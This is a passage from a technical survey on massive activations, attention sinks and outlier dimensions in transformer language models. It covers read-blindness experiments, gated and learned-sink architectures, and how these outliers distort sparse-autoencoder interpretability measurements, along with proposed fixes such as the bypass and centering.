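where sₖ is the squared length of the weights that read coordinate k and s̄ is the average over all coordinates. A coordinate with weights of average size scores 0.5, and one that the matrix ignores completely scores 1.

The researchers trained three LLaMA-style models and one Qwen3-style model, with 135 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as massive if it ever exceeded five times the median. Although this threshold is loose, only five to ten coordinates per model met it, and the largest activations were between 280 and 3,920.

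In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, the massive coordinates scored 0.75 for the matrix that computes values, in the highest-scoring layer. The weights applied to them are therefore about 58 per cent of the typical length. These weights are small but not negligible, and a massive coordinate can still have a large effect because it is so large. A second measure suggests that the matrices suppress massive coordinates more strongly, with 63 to 87 per cent of a massive coordinate lying in directions that have almost no effect on the matrices' output.

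The matrix that computes keys scored only 0.55. This fits the earlier evidence that a sink's key matters more than its value.

Even if an outlier is read only weakly, later blocks can cancel it, as one block near the end of LLaMA2-7B does. Rescaling can also still occur, because it happens during normalization, before the next matrix reads the vector.

### Forcing the blocks to read

To test whether massive activations depend on read-blindness in one place, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained three more versions of the 1.28-billion-parameter model. In two of them, the value matrix was kept orthogonal, so it read every coordinate equally strongly. One of these fixed the matrix at its random starting values, and the other let it learn while staying orthogonal. The third version fixed the two matrices that read the input to each feed-forward block at random orthogonal values.

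| Version | Perplexity | Largest activation | Blindness: values | Blindness: queries | Blindness: keys | Blindness: feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.21 | 2,270 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Value matrix fixed | 14.67 | 2,080 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Value matrix orthogonal but trainable | 14.24 | 2,120 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Feed-forward input matrices fixed | 13.67 | 681 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

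Massive activations formed in all three versions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that the blindness shifts to the matrices that remain free, but most of the scores barely change, so these matrices largely kept the blindness they already had. When the value matrix had to read everything, the feed-forward score rose only from 0.63 to 0.64 and the query score fell slightly. The one clear increase is in the key matrix of the third version, from 0.55 to 0.63.

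The perplexities don't suggest that the model needs such large outliers. The third version's peak was 70 per cent lower than the standard model's, and its perplexity was better by 0.54. The first version's perplexity was worse by 0.46, but its value matrix could not learn. When that matrix could learn, the difference shrank to 0.03.

The improvement in the third version is odd, because about two-fifths of its parameters stayed at their random starting values. The standard model was probably not well tuned for its five billion training tokens. Each version was run only once, so small differences could also be due to chance.

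### Useful function or self-maintaining habit?

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present three further results as evidence that training actively maintains massive activations. Each result could be explained even if the activations were not useful.

Feed-forward read-blindness distinguished the future massive coordinates from the others after 2,300 of the 20,000 training steps, while the blocks' strong amplification of those coordinates did so only after 4,500. The researchers acknowledge that this order does not show that one caused the other.

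They also found that changing the weights that multiply massive coordinates affects the loss more than changing the weights that multiply other coordinates. This may simply follow from the size of the activations. If an input is 40 times as large as usual, the same change in its weight changes the output 40 times as much.

The third result is that the AdamW optimizer's next step would have enlarged the massive activations in every layer of the trained model, mainly because of the optimizer's stored averages of past gradients rather than the newest gradient. But with the settings used here, the newest gradient makes up only a tenth of the average that sets the step's direction, so past gradients would normally dominate. Those past gradients also came from the prediction loss, so larger activations may have been helping the model recently.

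An outlier could therefore sustain itself once it has formed. When a coordinate is large, small changes in how blocks read it do a lot of damage, while writing more to it has little effect because normalization removes most of the difference. This could also be why the 51-million-parameter model regrew its massive activation within 300 steps, since its other weights had developed around the outlier.

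Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest a mixture of the two. They speculate that a language model may need some features that stay the same for every token, and that the feed-forward blocks enlarge a few of these to extreme values as a side effect. The version with a peak of 681 fits this view, because it kept its massive coordinates but did not need them to be so large.

### What released models use instead

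Qiu and colleagues compared four released models in their 2026 work on outlier-driven rescaling. Two have a built-in alternative to attention sinks and two do not:

| Model | Built-in alternative | Attention sinks on real tokens | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | none | yes | yes, above 1,000 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | gates | weaker | no, peak of 38.5 | yes, dimension 1572 |
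| GPT-OSS | learned sink scores | largely absent | no | yes |

We would expect this pattern if gates and learned sink scores take over the function of massive activations, which is how Qiu and colleagues explain GPT-OSS. Neither gates nor sink scores act on residual stream normalization, which could be why all four models keep their outlier dimensions.

The four models also differ in size, training data and architecture. Qwen3-Next's low peak may not be due to gates alone, because many of its layers use linear attention, which also lowered the peak in the two-billion-parameter experiments. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-OSS. According to the text, learned sinks remove attention sinks from real tokens, but according to a figure caption, all the models plotted have sinks to some degree.

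### Gates and learned sinks in newer models

Many newer open-weight models use one of the two alternatives. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a learned sink score in each attention head, as in GPT-OSS. DeepSeek-V3 relied on ordinary sinks.

DeepSeek-V4 may particularly need learned sinks. Its attention uses the same vector as both key and value, and RMSNorm scales these vectors to a standard size. An ordinary sink token needs a key that attracts attention and a value close to zero, which is difficult to get from one normalized vector. DeepSeek-V4 also uses the Muon optimizer for most of its weights, so comparing its outliers with DeepSeek-V3's would not isolate the effect of the learned sinks.

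Other developers have chosen gates. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated attention in the other 24, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In K3.1 Pro, released in November, those 24 layers use sparse attention but still have gates. Inkling 2 Mini, also released in November, has gated attention too, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

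These choices show that developers can build capable models with an explicit substitute, but not that the substitute does the work the outliers did. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that the Kimi K3 report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. The same paper found that gates did not reduce sinks in models of about a million parameters, so their effect may depend on scale or the amount of training.

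A learned sink does not always replace the ordinary one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of learned sink scores like those in GPT-OSS. In some heads the learned sink took most of the attention that would have gone to the first token, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not clearly or consistently improve, and the developers left the learned sink out of their final design. The billion-parameter model trained by Owen and colleagues also kept an ordinary sink token, even though it had an explicit key-value bias.

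## Would suppressing outliers make models easier to interpret?

Suppressing outliers would remove one known source of error in interpretability tools, but researchers can often avoid the error by correcting the tool instead. Massive activations can make a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding out what a model represents, look far more accurate than it is. They can also push unreliable features to the top of its importance ranking. Setting aside a single direction while training the autoencoder largely fixes the ranking. Few experiments have tested whether language models trained without outliers are easier to understand.

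### How sparse autoencoders work

A single number in the residual stream rarely corresponds to one recognizable concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature fires. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of thousands of features, but most of the z's are zero at any one token. The TopK version keeps only the k largest z's, where k might be 64.

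Researchers often judge a dictionary by how much of the activations' variance it reproduces. To find the features that matter most, they set each one to zero in turn and measure how much the language model's loss rises. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that massive activations distort both measurements.

### A misleading accuracy score

Massive activations occur at few tokens, but they can dominate the variance because it depends on squared values. Suppose one coordinate is 2,600 at one token in 100 and zero at the rest. Its variance is about 67,000. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variances add up to about 164, so the one coordinate accounts for 99.8 per cent of the total variance.

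Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. In the middle layers of ten language models, this share ranged from about 70 to 99.9 per cent. If the share is w, the fraction of variance that a dictionary misses is

total error = w · (error along the main direction) + (1 − w) · (error in everything else)

The autoencoders reproduced the main direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error came from the other directions. If w is the main direction's share of the total variance, the fraction of variance missed in the other directions is about 1 / (1 − w) times the fraction missed overall. This factor is about 890 in Qwen2.5-7B, where the autoencoder explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction.

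The neglected part of the activations, outside the main direction, contains most of the useful information about a text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognize topic, sentiment and emotion from Qwen2.5-7B's activations. The classifiers averaged 86 per cent accuracy with or without the main direction, and 39 per cent with the main direction alone.

### Important features that fail to recur

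If a feature reflects something real in the language model, it should appear again when researchers train a second autoencoder from a different random start. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if its cosine similarity to some direction in the second autoencoder was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

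This happens because a dictionary can build the main direction in many ways. It could use one feature that points along it, or two features that each point 60 degrees away on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel. These solutions are equally good under TopK training, so which one results depends on the random initialization. With two features, setting just one to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, and in this example the squared error is as large as if both were gone. Each feature therefore looks very important because of how the autoencoder happened to split the direction.

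Two experiments by Delisle and Tan support this explanation. In four of the models, removing only the sideways part of each top feature raised the loss 88 to 100 per cent as much as removing the whole feature. They also trained GPT-2 autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the z's, which is twice as large for the two-feature solution as for the direct one. With the penalty, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error barely changed.

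### Correcting the autoencoder

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to "bypass" the main direction. They subtract each activation's component along that direction, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the component back before the language model uses the result. The language model therefore keeps its massive activations, which it may need. When Delisle and Tan replaced the component in Qwen2.5-7B with its average over all tokens, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44.

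| Model | Variance along main direction | Top 50 features that recur, standard | Top 50 features that recur, bypass | Reduction in error outside main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% |
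| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% |

The bypass makes the top features much more reproducible, but it greatly improves reconstruction only in Qwen2.5-7B. Putting the standard autoencoder's output into that model raised its loss by 0.115, compared with 0.065 for the bypass version.

Researchers who already have a dictionary can get a similar ranking without retraining if they leave out every feature that points even slightly along the main direction. This excludes at most 4 per cent of the features, and between 77.5 and 96 per cent of the new top 50 then recur.

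It is less clear that the corrected features are easier to understand. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each top feature and another use the description to predict where the feature would fire. With the bypass, predictions improved for GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B but got worse for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers built on 20 features were about as accurate with the bypass as without it.

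In another test, they edited five top features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0 to 37.5 per cent in Pythia-1.4B but only to 2 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

Even with the bypass, only 44 to 68 per cent of features across the whole dictionary recurred. Massive activations can explain why the top of the ranking is unreliable, but not why so many other features differ between runs.

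### Where the distortion is small

The two Gemma models in the table had reproducible top features even without a bypass. The same was true of the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the main direction holds only 11 per cent of the variance and 96 per cent of the top 50 features recur.

In some models, the distortion comes almost entirely from the first token. Leaving out that token lowers the main direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. But the share stays at 99.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, because massive activations also occur at later tokens in that model.

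Many released dictionaries avoid most of the problem because of how their developers prepared or selected the activations. In the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the main direction is typically only 2 to 5 per cent larger than the total error. In Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the total error.

Qwen Scope's developers left out tokens with extremely large vectors when training their autoencoders. This works well for ordinary tokens, but the autoencoders fail on the excluded ones. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 autoencoder this way and tested it on all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, much worse than always guessing the average activation. Studying the sink tokens themselves requires another method, such as the bypass.

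### Outlier dimensions and features that never fire

Outlier dimensions also cause "dead" features in sparse autoencoders. These features never fire on any input, so they waste space in the dictionary. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that, with identical settings, almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72 per cent died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure.

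Before training, a feature's firing score is the dot product of its weights w with the activation x. If μ is the average activation, the score splits into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. If an outlier dimension makes μ very large, this part can be so negative that no input ever brings the score above zero. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

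γ = |μ| / |σ|

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. With 100,000 test inputs, their formula predicts that the share of features that start out dead for this reason is Φ(−4.26 / γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives almost none at γ = 1, 20 per cent at γ = 5 and 39 per cent at γ = 15, with a limit of 50 per cent. In a TopK autoencoder, many more can die because the same few features win the competition at every token.

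In real models, the ratio predicted the share of initially dead features well. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, its rank correlation with that share was 0.82 for negative scores and 0.89 for the TopK competition.

Training can revive features whose scores are always negative, but only as it adjusts the constant b to cancel the average. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of features were still dead after two million steps.

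Centering avoids the wait by setting b to a typical activation at the start. In the protein model ESM3, centering cut the share of initially dead features from 83 per cent to almost zero. A centered autoencoder with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an ordinary one with 8,192 features.

For Evo1, a genome model, about 58 per cent of features were still dead after training, even with centering. Four of the model's 4,096 principal components account for 99 per cent of the variance, so TopK never selects features that point in other directions. Whitening, which rescales the activations to have similar variance in every direction, eliminated the dead features.

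Dead features in autoencoders give little reason to suppress outlier dimensions in language models. Centering the activations made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia, and Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried. Those models were small, however, so larger ones with stronger outlier dimensions could behave differently.

Centering cannot replace the bypass. Subtracting the average removes a value that is present at every token, but a massive activation at a few tokens still adds a lot of variance. Delisle and Tan centered all their activations and still found the distortion.

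### Changing the model instead

Researchers can correct only the distortions from outliers that they have noticed, and each new interpretability tool may need its own correction. A model without outliers could avoid these distortions in every tool. Some such models perform as well as ordinary ones.

The closest comparison of the two approaches comes from image models. DINOv2, a vision model, develops very large vectors at some background patches. Meta, its developer, also released a version with registers, which are extra tokens that contain no part of the image and can hold these large values instead. Jiang and Dravid (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, moved the large values into an added token without retraining and got cleaner attention maps.

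Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the image patches under each condition:

| DINOv2 version | Variance along main direction | Total error | Error outside main direction | All features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| Standard, with bypass | 96.2% | 1.3% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
| Trained registers | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |
| Register added without retraining | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |

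Registers made the total error a reliable indicator of the error in the rest of the activation. But they did not make the activations easier to reconstruct, and fewer features recurred. The error percentages were measured on different activations, so the higher percentages do not prove that registers make a model harder to interpret.

An explicit component, such as a gate, may be easier to inspect than a function hidden in the first token. A researcher can read a gate's value directly, whereas a sink's equivalent function depends on attention scores, a key and a small value vector. This inference is reasonable, but the experiments on gated language models mostly measured performance and outliers, not how well people could understand the models. A separate component may still need explaining. For example, *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) applies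 sparse autoencoders to DINOv2's registers to find out what they do.

Kim and colleagues tested this directly in language models. They trained linear probes to predict the next token from each layer of a gated model and an ordinary one. The probes did about equally well on both, so removing most of the sink did not make information about the next token easier to extract.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made a larger change by fine-tuning GPT-2 models while replacing each LayerNorm in turn with a fixed scaling. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector fell from a peak of about 3,600 to between 300 and 500, similar to that of other tokens. The share of heads with attention sinks fell much less, from 55 to 45 per cent.

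The change made direct logit attribution, a method that estimates how much each attention head contributes directly to the prediction, exact. In the original GPT-2 Small, the method's average error was about half the size of the true effect. The error disappeared because the modified model uses a fixed scaling, which is linear, not because the outlier shrank. Attribution patching, another interpretability method, did not improve.

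Sinks can also be understandable without being suppressed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small models on computer code with most weights fixed at zero, which leaves few enough connections to trace by hand. One model had to predict whether a list should close with one bracket or two. An attention head averaged a signal from the opening brackets, and a later head compared the result with a strong sink. The later head switched on only if the list was nested, so the sink worked as a readable threshold.

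These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a less drastic option, which is to fine-tune an existing model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. The fine-tuned model's performance stays close to the original's, which suggests that clearer attention patterns may not require a new architecture.

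### Do findings from a modified model carry over?

A modified model can mislead researchers who use it as a stand-in for an ordinary one. Baroni and colleagues studied three neurons that help regulate how confident GPT-2 Medium is in its predictions. Holding any of them at its average value raised the original model's loss but did not affect the version without LayerNorm, which was overconfident. Someone who examined only the modified model would wrongly conclude that these neurons do nothing in GPT-2.

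Other design changes may cause similar problems. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), intervening on the most influential head changed up to 43 to 63 per cent of answers in models with standard multi-head attention, compared with 20 per cent in models whose heads share keys and values.

Some findings do carry over to ordinary models. Gao and colleagues predicted from the way their small model averaged brackets that it would fail to close very long nested lists correctly. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

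This question doesn't arise with the bypass or centering, because researchers apply them to the activations of the model they want to understand. It also matters less if developers deploy the modified model, as they do with several gated models. For those models, the useful test would be to train matched models with and without gates, apply the bypass to the ungated one, and compare how well people can use each model's features to predict and change its behaviour.
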